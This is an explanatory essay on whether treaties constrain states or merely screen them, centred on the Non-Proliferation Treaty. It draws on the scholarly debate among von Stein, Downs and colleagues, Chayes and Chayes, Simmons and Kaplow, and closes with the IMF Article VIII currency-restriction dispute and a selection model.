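# Selection Effects in Treaty Membership: Whether Agreements Constrain States or Screen Them

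## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the problem of selection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly every state belongs to it, and only a handful of members have tried to build a bomb since joining. Supporters count this record as a success for the treaty, but it may instead reflect which governments chose to join. If those governments mostly did not want nuclear weapons, they would have gone without them anyway, and their good conduct is not evidence that the treaty restrained them.

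The same difficulty arises with any agreement that states can decline. It is acute for the NPT because a government can keep even a strong desire for nuclear weapons secret.

Part of the treaty's reputation rests on a forecast. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told a news conference that by the 1970s the world might hold 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. Four states had the bomb then (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France), and nine have it now. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from this gap between forecast and outcome. It adds that dozens of countries have the money, scientists and engineering to build a bomb but have not done so. The gap on its own is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because Kennedy was warning of a possibility and may have overestimated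 how many governments wanted nuclear weapons.

### What members promise, and who they are

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It divides its members into two classes (full text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

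The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help or encourage non-nuclear states to get them. Non-nuclear members promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them. They must also accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards cover all nuclear material in a member's peaceful activities and are meant to detect any diversion of it into weapons.

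Inspection was weaker in the early decades than it is today. In 1991 coalition forces found that Iraq, a member since 1969, had a covert weapons programme that the safeguards had failed to reveal. The agency's board then required inspectors to look for undeclared material as well as check what governments declared. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol, which strengthens inspection in the countries that accept it.

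Article X allows a state to withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) put membership at 191 parties in May 2026, when the third review conference in a row ended without a common document. The figure includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the legal status of that withdrawal is still in dispute. Palestine, the newest member, joined in 2015. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

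Iran is the member whose position is least settled. It has enriched uranium to near weapons grade but insists its programme is civilian. AP reported in May that Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites the United States bombed in June 2025. In September, Murphy (2026) reported in Reuters's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency's board had referred Iran to the Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Iranian politicians have since debated leaving the treaty. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that in late November 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman said nobody had communicated any decision to withdraw and Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty.

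### Rewards, pressure and the objection to both

Scholars and diplomats usually explain this near-universal membership in one of two ways. The first is that non-nuclear states got something in return for joining. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members with the technology to share it, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Some states also have a security guarantee, which is a promise by a powerful ally to defend them, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons. These guarantees come from separate alliances rather than from the treaty itself.

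On paper, this bargain is not generous. Article VI sets no deadline, and Article IV does not specify how much help members will receive. Complaints that the rewards never arrived are part of the current debate in Tehran. In the Tehran Times article *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*, Iran's ambassador to Pakistan described growing public pressure to leave a treaty that had brought obligations and no tangible benefit.

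The second explanation is pressure from the superpowers. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised Washington and Moscow. CSIS, drawing on the historian Francis Gavin, credits that shock with bringing the two rivals together to create the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman modelled the result as collusion, in which the two superpowers held back their own allies. CSIS finds the model convincing for the Cold War but incomplete. China and France joined in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, all after the Cold War, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

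Both explanations assume that member states wanted nuclear weapons and had to be rewarded or pressured into forgoing them. That is plainly false of some NPT members, such as Nauru, Tuvalu, San Marino and the Holy See, and superpower collusion isn't needed to explain why they have no nuclear weapons. The selection objection extends this observation to most of the membership, including countries that could have afforded a weapons programme. It holds that most governments never wanted the bomb and signed because they gave up little by doing so. The political scientist Richard Betts described the treaty as an effect of non-proliferation and not a cause. On this view, the rewards and pressure were directed mostly at states that would have abstained anyway.

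Even if this objection is right, and rewards and pressure explain almost nothing about why many member states have no bomb, they could still explain why those states joined. A government with no interest in weapons may still need a reason to sign, since inspections are a nuisance and signing closes off an option that a later government might want. Arguments about the NPT often confuse the reasons states joined with the reasons they have no bomb.

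Counting how members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty behaved cannot show whether the treaty constrained them. Of the 191 parties, 186 count as non-nuclear. CSIS names five countries that tried to cheat by pursuing weapons covertly: Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria. (Iran denies it.) If that list is complete, the other 181 abstained. The record would look like this if 30 of the 186 would have pursued nuclear weapons without the treaty and it stopped 25 of them. It would look the same if only five would ever have pursued them and the treaty stopped none. The figure of 30 is invented, but the point does not depend on it.

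Differences between members and outsiders may reflect which states chose to join rather than any effect of the treaty. Three of the four states that never joined, or 75 per cent, have nuclear weapons, while fewer than 3 per cent of non-nuclear members appear to have even tried to acquire them. But India, Israel and Pakistan may have stayed out because they wanted nuclear weapons or wanted to keep the option open. If so, the treaty itself could have contributed nothing to the gap.

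### Patients who choose their own treatment

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) explains the problem with a comparison from medicine. Suppose doctors test a new drug by letting a mixed group of sick and healthy people choose whether to take it, then comparing the health of those who did and those who did not. Most of the sick will take the drug, hoping for a cure, while most of the healthy will refuse it because of possible side effects. Any difference the doctors find could come from the drug or from the illness that led people to choose it.

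In her example, selection makes the drug look worse than it is, because the people who take it were already ill. With the NPT, the bias should usually run the other way. The governments that sign most readily are those with no interest in nuclear weapons, while those that want them stay away, so the treaty would appear to prevent proliferation even if it had no effect.

That direction is likely but not certain. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supporters of the treaty worked harder to recruit the remaining holdouts, especially those with some nuclear capability. To the extent that they succeeded, the membership would include states more inclined towards weapons than free choice alone would have produced, and a simple comparison would overstate the treaty's effect less. Which states responded to rewards and pressure therefore matters for judging the treaty as well as for explaining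 its membership.

Medical researchers avoid the problem by randomly assigning sick patients to a drug or a placebo, so that the two groups are alike except for the treatment. Researchers cannot randomly assign states to sign a treaty. As von Stein points out, they cannot create a group of states that have the attributes of non-signatories but sign, or a group that have the attributes of signatories but do not.

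A *selection effect* is a difference between members and non-members that predates membership and led them to join or stay out. *Screening* occurs when a treaty sorts states by such differences, so that those already inclined to comply join and the others do not. *Constraint* is a change in a state's conduct that would not have occurred if the state had stayed out. It therefore depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what the same state would have done if its membership had been different. Von Stein's test is that if a treaty constrains, then, all else equal, a signatory would have complied less if it had not signed, or a non-signatory would have complied more if it had. A treaty can both screen and constrain, and how much it does of each is a separate question.

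Two counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Von Stein asks how one state would behave if its membership were switched and the rest of the world stayed the same. CSIS asks what would have happened if the NPT had never existed, and acknowledges that no such world can be observed. The answers could differ. Suppose a government loses interest in the bomb because its neighbours have all joined the treaty and let inspectors in. It would then forgo the bomb whether or not it signed, so its own membership constrains it very little. But without the treaty, its neighbours might have armed, and it might have followed them. Studies that compare members with non-members address von Stein's question and can miss this wider effect entirely.

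### Compliance and effect

A state complies with a rule when its conduct matches the rule, but the rule has an effect only if it changes that conduct. Tuvalu complies fully with the ban on making nuclear weapons, but the ban has apparently had no effect on what it does. Cases like this may account for most of the high compliance among the 186 non-nuclear members.

The treaty can also affect governments that break it. A government that runs a weapons programme in secret for fear of inspectors is violating the treaty, but the secrecy makes the programme slower and more expensive. Much of CSIS's case for the NPT rests on effects like this. It argues that the treaty made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop. Inspections helped to reveal parts of the North Korean and Iranian programmes, other governments could act on what they learned, and the agency later verified disarmament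 in Iraq and Libya. In CSIS's view, anyone who says that the treaty only screens states has to explain why none of this mattered.

The challenge is fair, but it concerns the few members known to have wanted weapons. For the other 181, CSIS can argue only that the prospect of detection must have deterred some, and it admits that successful deterrence leaves nothing to observe. CSIS may well be right, but its argument does not help determine whether the treaty dissuaded 25 governments from seeking weapons or none.

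Sometimes even a state's compliance is unknown. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that without information and access the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. ABNA24, an Iranian outlet hostile to Grossi, quoted his remarks in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*.

The withdrawal clause complicates what looks like the best single fact in the treaty's favour, CSIS's observation that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea left in 2003 and first tested a weapon in 2006, which CSIS takes as a sign that it found inspections a real obstacle. That is probably right, but a state that leaves before it tests also doesn't count against the members' record, because its bomb then belongs to a non-member. If Iran withdrew next year and then built a weapon, CSIS's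 statement would still be true. States can select themselves out of a treaty as well as into it. Only one has left the NPT in more than fifty years, too few to account for much of the overall record, although it was also the one member that went on to test a bomb.

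## How a treaty can sort states and how it can bind them

States choose what goes into a treaty as well as whether to join it, so selection starts during the negotiations. A government that expects trouble complying with a strict rule can press for a weaker one. If enough governments do this, the treaty will require little that its members weren't already doing, and nearly all of them will comply.

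Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised this possibility against scholars they called the managerial school. That school held that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement, and that the occasional breach should usually be managed rather than punished. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave three usual causes of apparent breaches: ambiguous treaty language, governments that lack the money or skill to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's actions. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

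Chayes and Chayes called states' tendency to comply with treaties a background assumption, and thought nobody could test it statistically. They said the same of the rival assumption, that states keep promises only when it suits them.

Downs and colleagues answer that a high compliance rate is hard to interpret without some measure of how difficult the treaty is to keep. They illustrate this with a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

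Downs and colleagues measure an agreement by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Like constraint, depth depends on a counterfactual. They suggest estimating that counterfactual from conditions when the treaty was signed, or from the trend in the years before, and they admit both estimates are crude.

### Depth and enforcement

The argument that deeper agreements need more enforcement rests on a model of two countries that tax each other's goods. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. Larger cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. The threat that the other country will respond by abandoning the treaty for a time deters cheating.

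In an example from Downs and colleagues, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general implication is that governments unable or unwilling to punish cheating will sign shallow treaties and keep them. An observer would then see high compliance and almost no enforcement, as the managerial school did.

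The early nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union fit this account. The SALT Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles while the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but let each side increase its missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent by 1985. The total number of weapons it allowed rose by 50 to 70 per cent.

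Later agreements are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF treaty eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, without enforcement provisions. They accept that such deep agreements exist, but they question how deep these two were, because the Soviet political system that supplies the baseline had since disappeared. This reply works better for START than for the INF treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. It also makes the theory harder to test, because no successful agreement could count against it if a change in what governments want always makes a treaty shallow in retrospect.

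Trade is better evidence for Downs and colleagues' argument, because the rules in this one policy area became stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization took over in 1995 with more demanding commitments, and approval for retaliation became automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the new commitments without the new penalties.

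They also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. They describe it as unusually ambitious and unusually badly kept. The treaty allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions each weighed nearly 36,000. Japan and Italy also broke the limits. Ambiguity explains some of the disputes over naval bases, but not why some ships were a fifth heavier than announced.

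Chayes and Chayes had answered part of this criticism three years before it appeared. They agreed that many treaties start with weak obligations, and saw this as a way to bring everyone in before tightening the rules. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by the same date. Chayes and Chayes also thought that governments sometimes discover their interests while negotiating. If so, the talks partly shape what a state would have done without the treaty, and a treaty that looks shallow when it is signed may already have had its effect during the negotiations.

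Downs and colleagues use the ozone case for the opposite purpose, noting that most of the cuts came before countries ratified the protocol. That timing could mean that the treaty merely recorded what producers had already decided to do, or that producers cut early because they saw the treaty coming.

Both sides also cite the rules against oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954, international limits on how much oil a ship could discharge had little success. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was close to complete. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stress that those officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance probably depended on both easy inspection and the threat of detention,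 since neither would deter much without the other.

### Splitting the gap between members and outsiders

A treaty's depth can also vary between members. The NPT, for example, requires almost nothing of Tuvalu and a great deal of Iraq. Averaging across all members combines such cases, and simple algebra shows how misleading the result can be.

Let *m* be the share of members that engage in *pursuit*, meaning an active effort to build nuclear weapons by a state that does not yet have them. Let *n* be the share of outsiders that do. Finally, let *m₀* be the share of the members that would have pursued weapons if they had stayed out. Then:

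*n* − *m* = (*m₀* − *m*) + (*n* − *m₀*)

The left-hand side is the observed gap. The first bracket on the right is constraint, the treaty's effect on its members. The second is selection, the gap that would have existed without the treaty. Researchers can count *n* and *m*, but they have to estimate *m₀* because it is a counterfactual.

In an invented world of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons. Half of those 20 would pursue them if left alone, and none of the other 80 would. A non-proliferation treaty is joined by 76 of the 80 uninterested states and 8 of the 20 that want weapons, so it has 84 members and 16 outsiders.

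| Effect of the treaty on the 8 members that want weapons | Members pursuing | Outsiders pursuing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 84 (4.8%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 32.7 points |
| Halves their pursuit | 2 of 84 (2.4%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 35.1 points |
| Ends their pursuit | 0 of 84 (0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 37.5 points |

A useless treaty produces a gap of 32.7 points, and one that halves pursuit among the members it could influence produces a gap of 35.1. Even a perfect treaty would widen the gap by less than five points compared with a useless one. In real data, with a few dozen relevant countries and disputes about what counts as pursuit, nobody could reliably distinguish the useless treaty from the one that halves pursuit by looking at the gap alone.

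In the second row, the treaty strongly affects the eight members that want weapons, cutting their rate of pursuit from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. The average effect across all 84 members is only 2.4 points because the other 76 needed no restraining. A finding that the NPT has little average effect on its members would therefore not show that it has little effect on the few that want weapons.

The answer also depends on which states the researcher asks about. If the 16 outsiders joined and the treaty halved their pursuit too, the effect on them would be nearly 19 points, about eight times the effect on the existing members. For this reason, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, insist that researchers specify in advance whether they are estimating a treaty's effect on members or on non-members.

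Recruiting more states can increase a treaty's real effect while shrinking the observed gap between members and outsiders. Suppose diplomats persuade four more of the states that want weapons to join the treaty that halves pursuit. These are marginal joiners, states that would have stayed out without a reward, a threat or some other push. The total number of states pursuing weapons falls from eight to seven, so the treaty now prevents more pursuit than before. But the gap shrinks from 35.1 points to 29.9, because more of the members are now states that want weapons.

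### Costs before joining and costs for breaking a promise

In the invented world, membership is evidence of whether a state wants weapons, even if the treaty has no effect on it. Before anyone signs, 20 per cent of states want weapons. Among members the figure is 8 in 84, or 9.5 per cent, and among outsiders it is 12 in 16, or 75 per cent. The gap arises because 95 per cent of the states that didn't want weapons joined, compared with only 40 per cent of those that did.

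*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a statement of intent believable. They can *sink costs* by taking on an expense at the outset, such as mobilising troops, that they will not recover whatever they do next. Or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they fail to do what they said, for instance because voters will punish them for backing down. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied in the 1950s how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend its interests around the world. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) applies both mechanisms to institutions.

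A burden that a government bears only before joining a treaty can screen states but cannot bind them, because it gives members no further reason to comply. A government may have to pass laws, win over a legislature or open its nuclear plants to inspectors before it joins. Such requirements keep insincere governments out only if they are more burdensome for them than for sincere ones, or if insincere governments value membership less. Inspections are arguably more burdensome for insincere governments, since they are a nuisance to a government with nothing to hide and a serious danger to one with a secret plant.

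Tying governments' hands can both screen them and bind them, as another invented example shows. Suppose membership is worth 4 units to any government and breaking the treaty carries a penalty of 10. One government knows it will want a bomb, which it values at 8. It gets 8 if it stays out and builds, 4 if it joins and complies, and 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 if it joins and cheats. It does best by staying out, so the penalty has screened it out.

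A second government thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it will ever want a bomb. Staying out of the treaty is worth 0.8 to it on average and joining is worth 4, so it joins. Years later its neighbour becomes hostile and it does want the bomb, which is now worth 8. The penalty for breaking the treaty is still 10, so it complies. The same penalty constrains this government, which would have built the bomb if it had stayed outside. Simmons and Hopkins argue that real treaties likewise screen and constrain states at the same time.

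This second government is easy to overlook in arguments about selection. It joined because it expected to comply, as the screening account predicts, but its expectation was wrong and the treaty then constrained it. This kind of constraint appears only after time has passed and circumstances have changed, so a study that covers only the first few calm years of a treaty would not find it.

In practice, governments often take on these burdens late. The NPT gives new members 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but Kaplow reports in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that the average delay has been nearly ten years. Only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995, rising to 87 per cent by 2010. Many of the late members presumably had no nuclear industry to inspect. Even so, for its first 25 years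 the treaty let a large part of its membership join without promptly taking on the main burden of membership, which makes that burden a poor screen.

Some experimental evidence suggests that politicians interpret costly signals roughly as the theory expects. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected their judgements of another country's resolve. The politicians differed in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. However, the study concerned resolve, and willingness to stand firm in a crisis is different from willingness to obey inspectors for decades. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two further mechanisms, one of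 which may fit safeguards better because its costs come in instalments, as those of inspections do.

### How the NPT might bind its members

The treaty's designers built detection more deliberately than any other channel. Dai, writing in *World Politics*, notes that the NPT's own organisation carries out both routine and special inspections, unlike most human rights bodies. Chayes and Chayes held that a high risk of discovery deters cheats even without sanctions, because it lowers their expected gain. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters only because of what other governments do next. The two views are closer than they seem for nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes years to build and a government caught halfway may lose its investment to sanctions or an air strike. The risk of discovery deters governments because they could suffer that loss.

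Breaking or leaving the treaty could also have worse consequences for a state than doing the same thing as an outsider. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the ABM treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built such a system without a treaty in place, the United States would have made a limited military or political response, but that building it in breach of the treaty would have brought "a hostile reaction across the board".

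Their own evidence is less dramatic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that was widely regarded as a deliberate breach of the ABM treaty. Washington complained for years and tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and Moscow eventually agreed to eliminate the radar. The breach did have consequences for the Soviet Union, but they were moderate and took years to take effect.

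For the NPT, Chayes and Chayes cite South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up plans for reprocessing plants (used to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel) under American pressure in the 1970s. Both relied on the United States for protection, so American pressure might have worked without a treaty. The withdrawal clause is a clearer reason to expect membership itself to matter, because a member that withdraws must give notice, which amounts to a public warning that it may be about to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they never had to give that notice.

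Pressure can also come from inside a country. Officials tend to treat a treaty rule as the default, and Chayes and Chayes say that anyone in government who advocates an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Campaigners and opposition parties can use the treaty in the same way. But according to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, this pressure makes a difference only if the supporters of compliance are strong enough to defeat those who benefit from the status quo, but not so strong that they would have won without the treaty.

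This channel seems weakest in the countries that caused the most concern. The five governments that CSIS lists as having pursued weapons covertly were all authoritarian, and their citizens could hardly campaign against programmes they did not know about. The channel is more plausible in a democracy with a capable nuclear industry, where ministers and scientists might argue for years about whether to keep the option of building weapons, and the treaty could decide the outcome.

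The treaty may also restrain a government by restraining its rivals. Kaplow (2022) argues in *Membership* that states hesitate to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same, so they join when the treaty appears to work. The signs they look for include a large membership, strong verification and a record of enforcement. He illustrates the argument with the decisions of Australia and Switzerland to ratify.

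If he is right, the spread of membership could itself reduce the number of interested states in the invented world from 20 to 15. If any of the other five signed, a researcher would record them as never having been interested, and so mistake the treaty's success for selection.

Kaplow's argument also conflicts with a suggestion by Downs and colleagues that governments may have to choose between depth and breadth. They propose that a regime might exclude states that would often need to cheat, so that the remaining members could set and enforce stricter rules. Kaplow replies that strict verification and enforcement can attract members by making everyone else's promises more believable. They may disagree because they are considering different subjects. Members of a trade agreement can still trade among themselves if they exclude a protectionist country, but excluding a likely proliferator from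 the NPT leaves its neighbours facing the danger they joined to avoid.

### When the wrong states join

Screening works only if governments that intend to comply join more readily than those that don't. When joining requires little of a government and earns it some approval, those that don't intend to comply can be more likely to join. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of complying, sometimes to appease a constituency at home or abroad.

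The UN Convention against Torture is the best-known example. The political scientist James Vreeland found that dictatorships with several political parties tend to torture more than other dictatorships and to join the convention more often. In his account, organised opposition gives these regimes more people to torture and puts them under more pressure to make concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one. James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff proposed that rulers sign to show their opponents how determined they are to stay in power, since a ruler who signs and carries on torturing risks prosecution if he ever loses it. In this account, signing is a costly signal, in Fearon's sense, that the ruler intends to break the treaty.

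A treaty can constrain even members that joined insincerely. Chayes and Chayes credit the human rights agreements with lending legitimacy to the revolutions of the 1980s against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Rulers who signed the agreements expecting them to have no effect had given their opponents commitments to cite against them.

Article IV of the NPT, which promises help with peaceful nuclear technology, could reverse the selection by making states that want weapons more likely to join. A government that secretly wants a bomb has more use for reactors and trained engineers than a small state such as Tuvalu does, and Iraq ran a covert weapons programme while it was a long-standing member. Suppose that in the invented world 16 of the 20 states that want weapons join, but only 56 of the other 80. If the treaty had no effect, 11.1 per cent of members and 7.1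 per cent of outsiders would pursue weapons, and the treaty would look harmful. If it halved pursuit among its members, comparing them with outsiders would show a benefit of only 1.6 percentage points, when the true effect was 5.6. Three of the four states that never joined the NPT have nuclear weapons, which suggests that selection into the treaty mostly does not work this way, although it may for some members.

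### What other governments learn from membership

Though scholars often assume that a treaty that only screens states makes no difference, Kaplow argues that the screening can change events because other governments see who joined and act on it. In the invented world, a member has a 9.5 per cent chance of wanting weapons and an outsider has a 75 per cent chance, so a country deciding whether to arm against its neighbour would have good reason to consider whether that neighbour had joined.

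Membership becomes weaker evidence of whether a state wants nuclear weapons as more of the world's states join. If 79 of the 80 states that did not want them joined, and 18 of the 20 that did, the chance that a member wanted them would be 18.6 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent for all states. The NPT is in roughly this position today.

Kaplow infers states' preferences by looking at several agreements together. Membership in one treaty shows only whether a state accepts a given amount of some policy. If a second treaty requires more and a third more still, states reveal different preferences by joining only the first, the first two or all three. Nuclear safeguards work a little like this. A member may have no agreement in force, a comprehensive one, or a small quantities protocol, which spares states with little nuclear material most declarations and inspections. The IAEA introduced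 a stricter version of that protocol in 2005, and states with any of these agreements can add the Additional Protocol. Kaplow counts seven combinations, each with some adherents.

Kaplow also examines how other governments respond when a state pursues nuclear weapons. They may think a state that has joined many non-proliferation agreements is easier to win back with diplomacy or inducements, and less likely to share the technology or threaten the existing order if it does acquire nuclear weapons. He finds that such states are less likely to face economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of his later book *Signing Away the Bomb*, reports the same pattern for costly enforcement in general. This suggests that even agreements that constrain no state could affect which countries other governments sanction or attack.

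The signal is noisy. Kaplow accepts that states join agreements for reasons unrelated to the policy, and a small quantities protocol may show only that a country has no reactors. His finding also raises a problem for the idea that a state faces worse consequences for breaking a treaty than for doing the same thing outside it. If a record of joining agreements earns a violator more lenient treatment, membership reduces the consequences of cheating for the states that have signed the most. A government planning a secret programme would then have a reason to sign as many agreements as it could, and the more governments did so, the less informative their signatures would be.

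## The dispute over currency restrictions under the IMF treaty

Much of what political scientists know about separating screening from constraint in real data comes from a dispute over currency restrictions. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states which had accepted one article of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty were much less likely than others to restrict payments abroad. Von Stein replied in 2005 that selection accounted for much of the difference. Simmons and a co-author answered her in the same issue of the journal, and later researchers have revisited the question. The main studies use largely the same data, so their results differ mostly because of their methods and assumptions.

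### What Article VIII forbids

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Article VIII of its treaty forbids members to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, interest on foreign debt, dividends and money that workers send home. Governments may still control flows of capital. Under this rule, the authorities must let an importer who owes money to a foreign supplier obtain the currency to pay. Governments in financial trouble are often tempted to refuse in order to save scarce foreign currency. Others ration it to favour the transactions they think will help their economies develop.

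A state can belong to the Fund for decades without accepting the Article VIII obligation. Under Article XIV, new members may keep the currency restrictions they already have, with no deadline for removing them. Simmons estimates that a member had about a 25 per cent chance of accepting Article VIII in its first five years and a 50 per cent chance within 31 years. Once a state accepts, it cannot formally withdraw the commitment.

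Each state's acceptance of Article VIII has a date, and the Fund publishes information on members' policies, so Simmons could code every state in every year as restricting payments or not. The Fund offers no direct reward for accepting Article VIII and no punishment for declining. It rarely penalises signatories that break the rule, although a breach can interrupt a loan. Any effect of signing is therefore easier to separate from the effects of rewards and penalties than it would be for most treaties.

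Violations are also common and, unlike secret weapons programmes, fairly visible. The Dominican Republic, a signatory throughout, restricted payments in all 31 years from 1967 to 1997. El Salvador did so in 27. Another 38 signatories had no violations, though some had signed only recently.

But selection is almost certain, because the Fund recruits signatories in a way that means most have already removed their restrictions when they sign. In its annual consultations, the Fund first encourages a government to remove its restrictions, and usually presses for acceptance of Article VIII only after the government has done so. As a matter of official policy, it also asks governments to satisfy themselves before accepting that they are unlikely to need restrictions in the foreseeable future.

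### Simmons's estimate

In the data that von Stein took from Simmons, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 per cent), while non-signatories did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent). The dispute is over how much of this gap of about 50 percentage points the treaty caused.

Simmons argued that signing ties a government's hands, in the sense used in the previous section, by putting its reputation with investors and traders at stake. Many governments announce that they will keep their currency markets open, and investors and traders have reason to doubt them. A legal commitment sets a published standard and subjects the government to regular scrutiny, which makes a reversal more embarrassing and more damaging.

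She also studied which states signed. When the share of signatories in a region rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the remaining states there signed rose by about 31 per cent, which fits her view that governments compete with their neighbours for business. Countries more dependent on trade signed sooner, while those that borrowed from the Fund signed later, so the Fund does not seem to have used its loans to pressure countries into signing. Democracies were no quicker to sign than other states.

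After controlling for economic conditions and other measured differences, Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories. The effect was greatest soon after a state had lifted its restrictions, and then it faded. Simmons interpreted this pattern as governments trying to rebuild a damaged reputation.

Simmons's controls could account only for differences she had measured. An *unobserved confounder* is an unmeasured factor that affects both joining and later conduct, and the obvious candidate is a government's commitment to open markets. A finance minister who believes in open markets will probably sign Article VIII, and will probably avoid restrictions whether or not he signs. Simmons recognised this problem but did not correct for it.

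### Von Stein's three equations

Von Stein first examined how states behaved before they signed, using data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. It fell a little further just after they signed, then rose somewhat about two years later. During those four years, future signatories' behaviour was not statistically distinguishable from that of existing signatories.

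To correct for unmeasured causes, she built a *selection model*, which estimates joining and later conduct together and lets their unmeasured causes be correlated. It has three equations, given here in simplified notation:

*S* = *a* + *bw* + *u*

*R*₁ = *c*₁ + *d*₁*x* + *e*₁

*R*₀ = *c*₀ + *d*₀*x* + *e*₀

*S* is a state's inclination to sign. *R*₁ is its inclination to restrict payments if it has signed, and *R*₀ is its inclination if it hasn't. Each is the sum of a baseline (*a* or *c*), measured characteristics (*w* and *x*, with weights *b* and *d*), and unmeasured factors (*u* or *e*). A state signs when *S* is above zero and restricts payments when the relevant *R* is above zero. Researchers see only the resulting decisions.

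If the correlation between *u* and *e*₁ is zero, the unmeasured reasons for signing are unrelated to the unmeasured reasons for restricting payments, and they do not bias an ordinary regression. If it is negative, states that signed more readily than their measured characteristics predict also restricted payments less than predicted. An ordinary regression would then overstate how much the treaty reduced restrictions, because it would attribute to the treaty some restraint that came from the governments' own leanings.

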